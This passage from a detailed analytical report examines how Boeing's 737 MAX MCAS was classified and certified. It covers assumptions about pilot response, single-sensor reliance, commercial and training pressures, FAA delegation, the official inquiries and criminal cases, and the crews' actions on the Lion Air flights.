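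| The pilot immediately reduces heavy control forces by re-trimming or changing configuration or flight conditions | AC 25-7C | Testers may assume this when they treat a force as short-term |
| The crew follows trained memory procedures to deal with the failure | No single passage; AC 25.1309-1A and AC 25.1322-1 come closest | Credit for a reasonable crew action; such actions normally appear in procedures and training, or count as basic airmanship |

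The first two assumptions draw on rules about aircraft. An applicant that assumes pilots will recognize and counteract a failure is assuming part of what section 25.672 requires it to show.

The third assumption comes from guidance on how heavy the controls may be. The rules allow a pilot to apply up to 75 pounds in pitch with two hands for a short time, but only 10 pounds for long periods. Testers use the guide's assumption about re-trimming to decide which limit applies after a failure. The convention is sensible for sorting test results, but Boeing used it to predict what airline crews would do during a malfunction they had never heard of.

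In 2019 Boeing also gave the NTSB three conclusions that supported the major classification. Pilots would recognize an unintended trim input from the moving trim wheel, the changed flight path or the greater force needed to move the column. They could return to level flight with the column alone or with stabilizer trim. They would recognize a continuous nose-down input as a runaway stabilizer and follow the procedure for it.

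The last conclusion fits MCAS poorly. The Indonesian investigators pointed out that a false MCAS activation did not look like a typical runaway, in which the stabilizer moves continuously. MCAS stopped at its limit or when the pilot trimmed, paused for five seconds and started again. A crew could reasonably think they had dealt with the problem. Boeing regarded the cutout switches as available but not required, so in its analysis a crew that never diagnosed a runaway could still cope by trimming.

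Boeing's assumptions also depended on how quickly the crew responded. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, as quoted by Satcom Guru, described a four-second allowance for a runaway stabilizer, the same total as in the autopilot convention. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS moves the stabilizer about 1.1 degrees in that time, less than half its low-speed limit. The review observed that the FAA had written this guidance for test pilots on test flights, but applicants seemed to treat it as a prediction of how pilots in service would respond.

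Section 25.255, a rule on flying an out-of-trim aircraft, also uses a three-second period. Boeing showed compliance with a stabilizer displacement of 0.6 degrees, which is three seconds of movement at the pilots' trim rate of 0.2 degrees per second. MCAS would move the stabilizer 0.81 degrees in the same time. The difference is modest, but it shows how a figure from an established test could carry over to a function that moved the stabilizer faster.

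### The simulator evaluation

Boeing first assessed the hazards of MCAS in late 2012 in its engineering flight simulator, which had a moving cockpit. It assessed a false activation up to the MCAS limit and one equivalent to a three-second runaway. Pilots experienced the malfunction in a wind-up turn and in level flight.

To simulate an unintended MCAS activation, Boeing injected a trim command that moved the stabilizer at the rate and for the duration of an MCAS input. The trim wheel turned, the column became heavier and the nose dropped. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to test the response to an unintended activation "regardless of underlying cause", so it did not simulate a faulty angle-of-attack sensor.

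It makes sense to begin this way because, early in a design, engineers often do not yet know every fault that could trigger a function, and the effect on the flight path is the same whatever the cause. A test tied to one fault could miss the others. But pilots respond to what they see, hear and feel, which depends on the cause. The test did not include the stick shaker or the airspeed and altitude warnings that accompany a false angle-of-attack reading. The NTSB did not find them in the stabilizer safety assessment either.

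The false reading can also trigger a stall warning, which, Lemme explains, activates elevator feel shift. This feature makes the column much harder to pull so that the pilot is less likely to deepen the stall. Injecting a stabilizer movement in the simulator would not activate it, so pilots there may have faced less physical effort, as well as less confusion, than a false reading would cause.

According to the same investigators' report, Boeing said that its pilots let the function run to its limit "and beyond" before they recovered, and that they could counter it with the elevator alone. These tests are better evidence than one in which the pilot intervenes after exactly three seconds. They show that the aircraft was controllable with the amount of stabilizer movement tested, but not how long an unprepared airline pilot would take to act.

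According to the House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX, a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation and found the outcome catastrophic. One run cannot show how often airline crews would be that slow. But Boeing could have expected a ten-second response from an ordinary crew, because Cardosi and colleagues cite eight to eleven seconds for an urgent alert.

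### Would a higher class have forced two sensors?

A catastrophic classification should have ruled out relying on one sensor, since no single failure may lead to a catastrophic outcome. The hazardous class has no absolute rule against single failures, so whether one sensor is enough depends on how often it fails. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that an angle-of-attack sensor would give false readings about once in 100,000 flight hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. That rate just meets the limit for a major condition but is 100 times the limit for a hazardous one. Lemme concludes that a hazardous classification would have required two sensors and two hardware paths.

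Lemme puts the actual rate of such faults at around 10⁻⁷ per hour, right at the limit for a hazardous failure, so Boeing could conceivably have tried to justify a single sensor with service data. It would also have needed to show that the flight control computer was equally dependable, and Lemme thinks the trim output from a single processor could meet only about 10⁻⁵. The computer already contained a second processor that could check the first, so a more dependable design did not need a new computer.

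A higher hazard class would also have required closer analysis. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports the Indonesian investigators' finding that the class exempted MCAS from more rigorous study that could have exposed its problems. In line with industry practice, Boeing drew fault trees only for hazardous and catastrophic conditions. A fault tree for unintended MCAS operation would have shown that one faulty sensor could cause it, because nothing checked that sensor's readings.

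Boeing used one sensor for MCAS even though it classed an unintended activation as hazardous in some conditions. It rated the malfunction as major in the normal flight envelope and hazardous in the operational flight envelope. The normal envelope covers routine speeds and manoeuvres. The operational envelope lies beyond it and, at the slow end, extends to the point where the stick shaker starts.

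Boeing then took from the flight test guide an estimate that an aircraft spends about one part in a thousand of its time outside the normal envelope. It divided the hazardous ceiling by that fraction:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴ per flight hour.

A sensor with a fault rate of 10⁻⁵ easily meets this limit. The limit for the more severe condition was ten times looser than the limit for the major condition, so Boeing reasoned that any design that met the limit for the normal envelope would meet both.

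The calculation works if the pilot enters a steep turn for unrelated reasons and MCAS then malfunctions, because the two events are independent and their probabilities multiply. But it fails if the malfunction itself drives the aircraft out of the normal envelope, for example by pushing it into a dive. The fraction is then close to one, the limit returns to 10⁻⁷, and a single sensor with the assumed fault rate is inadequate. Two readers of Satcom Guru made this objection in the comments.

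Lemme distinguishes between a safety function that fails to act when needed and one that acts when it should not. In the first case, if the function is rarely needed, the designer can fairly count that rarity when working out how often its absence will matter. In the second case, the designer should not count it, because the function's own action creates the emergency. Lemme found the same distinction in *Handling the Big Jets*, a textbook by D. P. Davies first published in 1967, which discusses devices that push the column forward to prevent a stall. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected for a different reason. Its members believed that the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant to help testers choose flight test cases, and said that using it to comply with section 25.1309 was not standard industry practice.

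Even when Boeing analyzed a failure classed as catastrophic, it did not catch the risk from a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. The failure, analyzed in the flight control computer's safety analysis, was an autoflight malfunction at low altitude that led to an unsafe flight path. One branch of its fault tree was a trim runaway that the column cutout failed to stop. Boeing calculated that input failures would cause an undetected false MCAS signal less than once in a billion hours. As Lemme reads the analysis, it treated any electrically valid angle-of-attack signal as accurate, but a vane bent by 20 degrees could still send a valid signal.

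The analysis of the air data system allowed for false readings at 10⁻⁵ per hour, but it covered only their effect on airspeed and altitude, leaving the effects on other systems that used the data to be assessed elsewhere. One of its fault trees also wrongly required a false sensor reading and the loss of a heater warning to occur together, when either was enough. Boeing corrected this in June 2019. The stabilizer analysis, the third of the set, covered the function that could endanger the aircraft, but it had no fault tree for unintended MCAS operation because that hazard was classed as major.

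A higher hazard classification would therefore have led to a second sensor only if someone had traced a plausible but false sensor reading through all three analyses. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that nobody had assessed MCAS as a complete function.

### Why repeated activation seemed no worse

Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated MCAS activations. According to the passages that Satcom Guru quotes from the Indonesian report, they judged these no worse than a single activation because they assumed that the crew would trim the aircraft back each time, so every new activation would start from the same safe condition as the first. But *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (Anchorage Daily News, 2019) quotes the investigators as finding that the failure scenarios did not include multiple activations. Both can be true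 if the team discussed the case but never assessed it as a separate failure condition.

The reasoning depends on complete corrections. Suppose that each activation moves the stabilizer d degrees nose-down and the pilot trims back r degrees. After n activations, the aircraft is out of trim by

n × (d − r) degrees.

If the pilot fully reverses each MCAS movement (r = d), the net displacement is zero after any number of rounds and Boeing was right. If MCAS moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot restores only 2, the aircraft is 2.5 degrees out of trim after five rounds and 5 degrees after ten, the same as after two full activations with no correction.

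With flaps up, the pilots' switches moved the stabilizer at 0.2 degrees per second, more slowly than MCAS did. Undoing a complete 2.5-degree command would have meant holding the switch for 12.5 seconds. A pilot who interrupted MCAS early would have had less to undo. Tapping the switch a few times would have recovered very little and still reset MCAS.

After the first crash, pilots in a simulator tried repeated MCAS activations without trimming between them. One activation took significant force to hold, and after two, a participant described the column as "too heavy". Boeing could have run this simple test before 2017 if it had doubted that crews would re-trim fully. The Indonesian investigators concluded that repeated activations without adequate trimming would increase the crew's workload, and that Boeing should therefore have reconsidered the effects of the failure.

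### Did the classification comply with the rules?

Boeing has a serious case that it followed accepted practice. The 1988 circular allowed full credit for a reasonable crew action and did not require a measured response time. The four assumptions resembled FAA rules and guidance, and Boeing applied them to all its models. A runaway stabilizer was a familiar hazard, and pilots were trained in the procedure for it. By Lemme's account, angle-of-attack sensors on Boeing aircraft had given false high readings about 30 times in 18 years, with no serious outcome before the MAX. Boeing told investigators that its treatment of the two flight envelopes was consistent with FAA regulations and its own process.

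Lemme severely criticized the result of the MCAS safety assessment but saw no sign of concealment in it. The engineers had stated their methods and assumptions openly. In his view, they used the analysis to justify a design they already had, and a test built around the expected pilot response then appeared to confirm it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review similarly reported a perception that Boeing's hazard assessments documented designs rather than shaping them. It also found that Boeing went against its own instructions for safe design by relying mainly on pilot action before trying to remove the hazard or add protection.

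The NTSB made a narrower criticism that is harder to answer. In its view, Boeing used the permission to assume a correct crew response without doing all the work that went with it. The circular gave that permission only if the design minimized crew errors, and Boeing could not show this for a false sensor reading without examining all the warnings that the reading would cause. The NTSB did not say that Boeing had broken the rules. It also blamed the FAA's guidance, which gave applicants no clear direction on how to account for several warnings at once.

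The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought some of the guidance was out of date, including the parts on how quickly pilots recognize and react to failures. Its chairman, Christopher Hart, wrote in his covering letter that compliance with every applicable regulation "does not necessarily ensure safety", because regulations cannot cover every way complex systems interact.

The flight test guide might have required protection against a single sensor failure regardless of hazard class. It says that no single failure should mistakenly trigger a stall identification system, which acts on the controls to make a stall unmistakable, for instance by pushing the nose down. Boeing maintained that MCAS only improved the aircraft's handling and was not such a system. The review team could not completely rule out that MCAS and the related functions served to identify or protect against a stall, and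 asked the FAA to examine this. The March 2016 revision weakens Boeing's position, since the NTSB records the revision's purpose as improving low-speed "stall characteristics and identification".

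## Schedule, cost and delegation in the 737 MAX programme

Boeing classified an MCAS malfunction as a "major" hazard on the assumption that pilots would notice it and correct it with skills they already had. The company had a commercial reason to want this to be true. It was telling airlines that pilots of the older 737 could move to the MAX without simulator training, and a function that needed special training would have broken that promise. Internal documents show that the training goal influenced what equipment Boeing fitted and how it described MCAS, but the evidence that it influenced the hazard classification is indirect.

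### Competition with the A320neo

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo, a version of the A320 with more efficient engines. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, concluded that this competition put "tremendous financial pressure" on the programme. Senior managers kept a clock in their conference room that counted down the days to the first power-on in the factory and to the first flight. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from avionics regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. It also considered cutting 3,000 hours of flight test support and 8,000 hours on an engineering flight deck simulator. After the first flight in 2016, the company gave the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, restricted stock options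 for keeping to the schedule.

Most large engineering programmes have deadlines and budget cuts. The committee's staff did not link the lost hours to any specific test of MCAS. The simulator hours would matter most for pilot response, but the evidence shows only that Boeing considered cutting them.

Even without a deadline, a manager could have made the mistake Teal made in March 2016, when he approved the extension of MCAS to low speed. By his own account, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly, nor did he know about the test pilot's ten-second response in 2012. He told the committee's staff that he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom he supervised.

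### Certification on a 1967 certificate

Boeing asked the FAA to amend the type certificate that the first 737 had received in 1967, rather than applying for a new one for the MAX. Under the Changed Product Rule, section 21.101, the changed parts of a design, and the parts affected by the change, must normally meet the rules in force on the date of application. Unaffected parts can keep their earlier approval. An applicant may also use an older version of a rule for a changed part if the current version would add little safety or be impractical.

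Cost can openly influence a certification decision. Since 1982, airliners with new type certificates have commonly had an engine indicating and crew alerting system, which displays faults and helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first. The FAA let Boeing leave this system off the MAX after accepting the company's argument that installing it would be impractical and expensive. The 737 is Boeing's only airliner family without one. The House committee's staff thought the system might have reduced the crews' confusion in both accidents, which is plausible but untested.

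In January 2020 the Special Committee to review the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) Aircraft Certification Process, a panel of five experts appointed by the Secretary of Transportation, took a favourable view of the amended certificate. Its members reported in the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) that they had asked nearly everyone they interviewed whether a new certificate would have led to closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft, and that all the experts they asked said no. These experts had a point, since the FAA would have spent much of the extra effort on parts of the 737 that had flown safely for years. But an applicant for a new certificate must meet all the current rules, including those on crew alerting, unless the FAA grants an exemption, so a new certificate could have made a difference at least to crew alerting.

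The Joint Authorities Technical Review was more critical. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule, which worked for separate changes but did not adequately address the cumulative effect of many changes, interactions between systems, or human factors. Boeing's list of twelve significant changes had separate entries for the new engines, longer nose gear and reshaped tailcone but included MCAS under "system revisions", which shows how easily such a function could escape attention.

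### The promise of no simulator training

The FAA has five levels of training, A to E, for pilots moving between related aircraft. Level A requires only reading. Boeing's target for the MAX was Level B, which allows computer-based lessons and does not require a simulator. Teal told the House committee's staff that Level B was a "design objective" of the programme.

In December 2011 Boeing agreed to discount every MAX it delivered to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. By January 2017 Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more. At $1 million per aircraft, the clause could have cost Boeing $200 million on the firm orders alone, or $391 million if Southwest exercised every option.

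In February 2013 a Boeing engineer proposed a synthetic airspeed indicator, which computes the aircraft's speed independently so that it can be compared with the measured value. The 787 already had this safety feature. Managers rejected it for the 737 MAX because of its cost and because it could have jeopardized the goal of avoiding simulator training. Nobody can say whether it would have prevented either crash.

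The other decision was how to describe MCAS. Boeing had recognized by May that MCAS put Level B at risk. In June its employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to the existing speed trim system, at least partly because, according to the minutes, emphasizing that it was a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". The description was defensible, since Boeing had built MCAS as an extension of speed trim. How much the wording affected the FAA's scrutiny is less clear, because the agency did review MCAS as part of the flight controls.

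Boeing also committed itself publicly before the FAA had decided, telling airlines in a July 2014 press release that pilots already qualified on the previous model would not need a simulator course. FAA staff were still questioning that assumption, and the agency did not give provisional approval for Level B training until August 2016. It estimated that pilots could complete the approved course in about two hours, well under Boeing's 16-hour limit.

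Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, defended the goal of avoiding required simulator training. In 2015 he had warned senior managers that a simulator requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some customers, because there were too few simulators. When colleagues raised a possible requirement in March 2017, he replied that "Boeing will not allow that to happen". The FAA had already made its decision by then, so the email is better evidence of his attitude than of what caused the decision. A few months later he talked an airline out of simulator training it had been considering, which changed how pilots prepared. Even so, a simulator course might not have covered an MCAS malfunction, because Boeing had taken MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

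### Removing MCAS from the manual

In March 2016, Teal and the programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, approved the extension of MCAS to low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the Flight Crew Operations Manual, which pilots use to look up systems and procedures. The FAA agreed. The House committee's staff could not tell whether anyone at Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

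The FAA officials who approved the removal did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash, although Boeing had begun telling the agency about it in July 2016. This could happen because the FAA's Aircraft Certification Service judged the design, while its Aircraft Evaluation Group, part of the Flight Standards Service, evaluated the training that pilots would need. The Special Committee described Flight Standards as a separate organization with its own leadership and culture, and warned that design and operational requirements could become disconnected. It recommended that the evaluation group be kept aware of design changes made after the first certification plan.

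Boeing justified removing MCAS from the manual on the grounds that the manual still described the procedure for a runaway stabilizer. Its analysis assumed that pilots could deal with an MCAS malfunction without knowing the source. If that assumption was right, a page about MCAS would have given pilots more to read without changing what they did. In January 2019, after the Lion Air crash, Boeing still called this rationale "valid" and proposed Level A training for MCAS. The FAA replied on March 1 that the revised software might not qualify for Level A. The Ethiopian Airlines crash happened nine days later.

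The argument is circular unless someone tests the assumption it rests on. Removing the description of MCAS made it harder for pilots to respond as the certification assumed they would. Pilots who knew nothing about MCAS had to recognize its malfunction from the moving trim wheel and the feel of the column, amid whatever other warnings the bad sensor set off. The officials responsible for training allowed the removal without knowing that MCAS could now move the stabilizer about four times as far as before.

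### What the FAA delegated and what it kept

Since its founding law of 1958, the FAA has let applicants' authorized staff make some compliance findings, a practice called delegation. Boeing has held an Organization Designation Authorization since 2009, under which it appoints these employees according to FAA guidelines. They remain on Boeing's payroll but represent the FAA when they make a finding. The Special Committee counted 1,399 of them, more than the roughly 1,340 people in the FAA's Aircraft Certification Service.

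Without delegation, the FAA would need far more staff or would certify far fewer designs. Company engineers also tend to know new technology better than regulators do. Congress has repeatedly supported the practice, and the Congressional Research Service reports that European authorities use similar approaches. It also notes a potential conflict between assuring safety and the competitive pressure to deliver aircraft.

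The FAA can't delegate exemptions, special conditions or approvals of unproven technology. For the rest of the MAX certification, it decided plan by plan how closely to be involved. At first it kept 58 of the 93 detailed certification plans and 67 of the 129 flight test plans, then delegated more of the certification plans as the project advanced.

The FAA initially kept approval of MCAS for itself. The Special Committee wrote that the agency retained design approval of the flight controls, including MCAS, "through the end" of certification, but also that it delegated the task to Boeing's authorized staff after several years of review. The two statements probably mean that FAA engineers examined MCAS for years and Boeing's staff made the later findings. The FAA flew its own tests with MCAS working and with it switched off, but these did not show what happens when MCAS acts on false data.

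Delegation also affected what the FAA learned. The House committee's staff identified four instances in which Boeing's authorized representatives did not tell the agency something important.

- One agreed in 2013 to the plan not to emphasize that MCAS was a new function.
- At least four knew about the test pilot's ten-second response, which Boeing recorded in at least six internal documents on MCAS requirements from 2015 to 2018.
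- In 2016 one raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activations and false sensor data.
- After certification, one accepted a delay until 2020 in repairing an alert that was supposed to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. It did not work on more than 80% of the fleet.

The third instance is the most troubling, because the delegation system nearly worked. In December 2015, a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. During a test flight in June 2016, MCAS countered a pilot's attempts to trim, and a representative asked what faulty readings might do. Colleagues, particularly test pilots, discounted the concern. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim".

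Nobody has shown that schedule pressure caused these omissions. The committee's staff acknowledged that not all of them broke FAA rules, and Boeing said it was not required to share the documents containing the ten-second finding. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorized representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about consequences if they reported it. But the survey covered Boeing's representatives in general, so it cannot show that pressure changed a finding on MCAS.

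Delegation alone cannot explain the training failures, because the FAA's own employees set the training level and approved the removal of MCAS from the manual without knowing about the redesign. Having the FAA make more findings itself would not have helped these employees unless the agency's engineers had also told them what they learned from Boeing.

### The official inquiries compared

Four official inquiries examined the process with different powers and purposes. The last was *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight of the 737 MAX 8* (2021), an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general.

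| Inquiry | How it worked | Judgement of the process | Delegation and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Authorities Technical Review, October 2019 | Specialists from ten aviation authorities and NASA studied compliance documents and received briefings | The parties followed the Changed Product Rule, but it missed cumulative effects and human factors | The FAA had too little involvement in MCAS; there were signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegated staff |
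| Special Committee, January 2020 | Five experts held interviews and briefings with a mandate not to find fault | The FAA and Boeing followed the process, and the FAA chose its level of involvement appropriately | Delegation is appropriate and effective; concerns about undue pressure need attention |
| House committee, September 2020 | Democratic staff gathered about 600,000 pages and held two dozen official interviews | FAA oversight was "grossly insufficient" | Excessive delegation eroded oversight, and representatives failed to pass on information |
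| Inspector general, February 2021 | Auditors reviewed certification and delegation | The parties followed the process, but FAA guidance dealt poorly with new technology in old models | The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's MCAS assessments until after the first crash; Boeing's structure did not ensure independence |

Much of the disagreement arises because the inquiries set out to judge different things. The Special Committee mainly asked whether the FAA and Boeing had followed the certification process. Its instructions excluded a technical evaluation of the aircraft or of the assumptions behind its approval. Its favourable verdict is therefore weak evidence that the assumed pilot response was sound, and its members thought some assumptions about pilot performance might no longer be accurate. The House committee's staff worked for one political party and used strong language, but they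 quoted internal emails and minutes that readers can judge for themselves.

Early news coverage stated some of the international review's findings more strongly than the review did. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reported that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's proposed certification work properly. Insurance Journal (2019) quoted the finding that the agency had assigned "an inadequate number" of specialists. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reported that Boeing had not briefed regulators adequately, while PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that Boeing had withheld key information. The review's chairman was more cautious in his covering letter. He asked whether poor communication had contributed to the failure and recommended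 examining whether a less bureaucratic delegation process would improve it. Forgetting to tell the regulator about a change calls for a different remedy than hiding it, although both leave the regulator equally uninformed.

### The criminal cases

Prosecutors focused on what Boeing had told the Aircraft Evaluation Group. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to defer prosecution. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group about MCAS. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. The department said that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it, a much narrower account than the House committee's.

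A grand jury indicted Forkner in October 2021. Prosecutors alleged that he had learned in November 2016 that MCAS operated at low speed and had kept this from the FAA. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not properly informed him and that he was a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him of all four remaining fraud charges in March 2022. Boeing had admitted to a deception through its pilots, of whom only Forkner stood trial. His acquittal did not settle whether the FAA had been misled, because a conviction also required proof of his intent beyond reasonable doubt.

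In 2024 the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea agreement that December. The department and Boeing then reached a new agreement without a guilty plea, and in November 2025 the judge granted the government's request to dismiss the charge against Boeing. Relatives of the victims challenged the dismissal in an appeals court.

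### Did the training goal influence the hazard class?

Boeing first assessed the hazards of MCAS in late 2012, about a year after it signed the Southwest contract. Ordinary company practice is enough to explain the original hazard class of "major", since Boeing used the same assumptions about pilots on models with no such contract. The timing is therefore only weak evidence that commercial pressure kept the class there.

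Pressure may have mattered more when people had reason to reconsider their assumptions about pilots. If Boeing had concluded in 2016 that pilots could not be expected to handle repeated activations without preparation, it would have had to redesign MCAS or teach pilots about it. More training could have threatened Level B, and a redesign would have taken time when certification was near. It is reasonable to infer from these incentives that engineers could see, without an order from management, that reopening the question would be unwelcome. However, the emails quoted by the House committee's staff show colleagues dismissing the concern on technical grounds.

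### What an assessor could have checked

An assessor could have tested the assumption about pilots without knowing about the Southwest contract. Requesting the current MCAS requirements would have revealed both the outdated limit in the stabilizer safety analysis and the ten-second finding. An assessor could also have asked Boeing's authorized representatives to list the safety concerns they or their colleagues had raised, including those Boeing considered closed.

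Before agreeing to the request to shorten the manual, the FAA officials responsible for training could have asked the agency's engineers, and Boeing's, whether MCAS had changed or was about to change. They could have asked again before approving Level B training in August, by which time Boeing had told the agency about the planned extension of MCAS.

Boeing's July 2014 press release committed the company to a training level before the FAA had evaluated one, which was a reason for an independent test. The FAA already planned to have a group of its own pilots and industry pilots fly the MAX to determine what training was needed. It could have given some of them an unannounced false angle-of-attack reading in a simulator, along with all the warnings it triggers, and timed their responses.

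## What the crews did in the two 737 MAX accidents

Boeing's simulator assessment of MCAS had not included a faulty sensor or the alerts it triggers. Three airline crews faced both in flight between October 2018 and March 2019. One crew landed safely, but the other two crashed, and 346 people died.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize the stabilizer's movement, re-trim at once and, if the movement continued, carry out the runaway-stabilizer procedure. The NTSB found that the crews' responses did not match these assumptions on any of the three flights, including the one that landed.

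### The flight before the accident

On 28 October 2018 an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor of a nearly new Lion Air 737 MAX. The captain's speed and altitude displays had been failing on and off for two days. According to the final *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, the replacement sensor had an error of 21 degrees. The recommended test equipment was not available in Denpasar, so the engineer used the permitted alternative, moving the vane to its top, middle and bottom positions and checking a computer's reading at each. The engineer did not record the readings, and the test did not catch the error.

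That evening another crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta. The captain's stick shaker started as the nose lifted and continued for the whole flight. Alerts showed that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and a light indicated a pressure difference in the system that gives the control column its feel. Once the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed nose-down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed back, and did so several more times before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, and he turned it off again. The crew completed three checklists and flew on to Jakarta with manual trim.

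This flight came closest of the three to what Boeing had assumed. But the crew recognized the problem only after several MCAS commands, and they had help from a third pilot travelling in the cockpit, which no safety assessment would count on.

The crew's success also did little to help the next crew. After landing, the captain reported the disagreement alerts and the feel light, but not the stick shaker or his use of the cutout switches. The alert for disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors did not work on this aircraft, and KNKT concluded that only the maintenance tasks for that alert would have fixed the fault. Lion Air returned the aircraft to service the next morning with the same sensor.

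### Lion Air 610

The times in the table run from liftoff. A trim unit is about one degree of stabilizer movement, and a lower number means more nose-down trim.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | Left sensor reads 21 degrees above the right; the captain's stick shaker is already active |
| 0:04 | First officer reports that the airspeeds disagree |
| 0:57 | Captain calls for the memory items for unreliable airspeed; the first officer does not respond |
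| 1:53 | Flaps reach the up position; MCAS trims nose-down for about 10 seconds, from 6.1 to 3.8 units |
| 2:04 | Captain, who has just asked for flaps again, trims nose-up for 5 seconds |
| 4:47 | Flaps are fully up again and MCAS resumes |
| 4:47 to 10:02 | MCAS acts 21 times; the crew trims against it each time |
| 10:08 | Captain asks the first officer to take over |
| 10:20 to 11:13 | MCAS acts five more times; the stabilizer moves from 5.4 to 0.3 units |
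| 11:14 | Recording ends |

MCAS works only with the flaps retracted, so extending them stopped it for more than two minutes. The pilots had no way to know this, since neither the flight manual nor their training covered MCAS. They later retracted the flaps without any recorded discussion.

For the next five minutes the captain trimmed against MCAS and largely succeeded, keeping the stabilizer between about 4.5 and 6.3 units. But the sensor still read high, so each time he released the switch another five-second countdown began, and MCAS issued a new command about every 16 seconds. Because his switches moved the stabilizer more slowly than MCAS did, he needed nearly seven seconds of trimming to undo five seconds of MCAS trim. His flying roughly supports Boeing's view that a pilot who re-trims fully can cope with repeated activations, but the trimming occupied him continuously, and he never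 identified the cause.

The first officer could not help much with the diagnosis. He spent 72 seconds finding the checklist for unreliable airspeed, a reasonable choice given the alerts, and then read it aloud while answering a controller who kept assigning new headings. KNKT found that the crew never identified a runaway stabilizer, and attributed their difficulty in controlling the aircraft partly to the many alerts, the repeated MCAS commands and the radio traffic.

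After the handover, the corrections became too short. The first officer responded to an eight-second MCAS command with one second of trim. The next command lasted three seconds, and he trimmed for about five seconds in all. After another eight-second command, he trimmed for two seconds. The force he had to hold on the column rose from 65 pounds to 82 and then 93. In less than a minute the aircraft was in a dive from which it did not recover, and all 189 people on board died.

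His training record included remarks about his manual flying and situational awareness, and an assessor noted in 2016 that he had difficulty controlling the aircraft by hand. He still passed his latest proficiency check two months before the accident, and he had over 4,000 hours on the 737. A safety assessment that relies on the crew has to cover qualified pilots with weaknesses like his.

### The November 2018 directive

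On 7 November, nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding order to operators. According to the NTSB, the directive expanded the flight manual's runaway-stabilizer procedure for cases of false angle-of-attack data. It described the symptoms, including column forces that grow as the nose-down commands repeat, and told pilots to set the switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight. The directive did not ground the fleet or change MCAS.

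Boeing had sent operators similar advice, though neither its bulletin nor the directive named MCAS. In the text copied to a pilots' forum under the title *Boeing Bulletin*, the company warned that the stabilizer could start moving again five seconds after the pilots released the trim switches. It could reach its nose-down limit unless they countered the movement completely and also used the cutout switches. The order of these steps mattered because the cutout switches also disable the pilots' electric trim. The directive said that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the column before cutting off the motor, but it presented this as an option.

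The FAA had a reasonable case for this kind of interim measure. The procedure already existed, a crew had used it successfully on the same aircraft the day before the accident, and pilots now had a description of the symptoms. But the FAA was again relying on a response that nobody had tested with a representative group of airline pilots and all the alerts present. The earlier crew's success was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because they recognized the problem only after several MCAS commands.

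### The FAA's risk analysis

In December 2018 FAA engineers assessed the risk with the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, the agency's standard method for airliners already in service. They estimated that without a change to MCAS the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, according to the House committee's 2020 report. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, told a December 2019 hearing that the analysis appeared to assume that 99 crews in 100 would follow the directive and react correctly within ten seconds. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2019 that the FAA expected the warning to pilots to give Boeing about ten months to design and install new software.

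The estimate of 15 accidents far exceeded what the certification rules allow, which is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. At that rate, 15 accidents would take 15 billion hours, or 1,000 years for a fleet of 5,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year. The FAA's own figures therefore implied that MCAS needed a redesign. The remaining question was whether the fleet could safely keep flying in the meantime.

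The answer depends heavily on the share of crews who fail. As an illustration (not the FAA's own calculation), suppose 350 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, for a total of 875,000 hours in ten months. At Boeing's assumed rate of one false sensor reading per 100,000 hours, about nine crews would face the fault.

| Share of crews who fail | Expected accidents in ten months |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.09 |
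| 1 in 10 | 0.9 |
| 1 in 3 | 2.9 |

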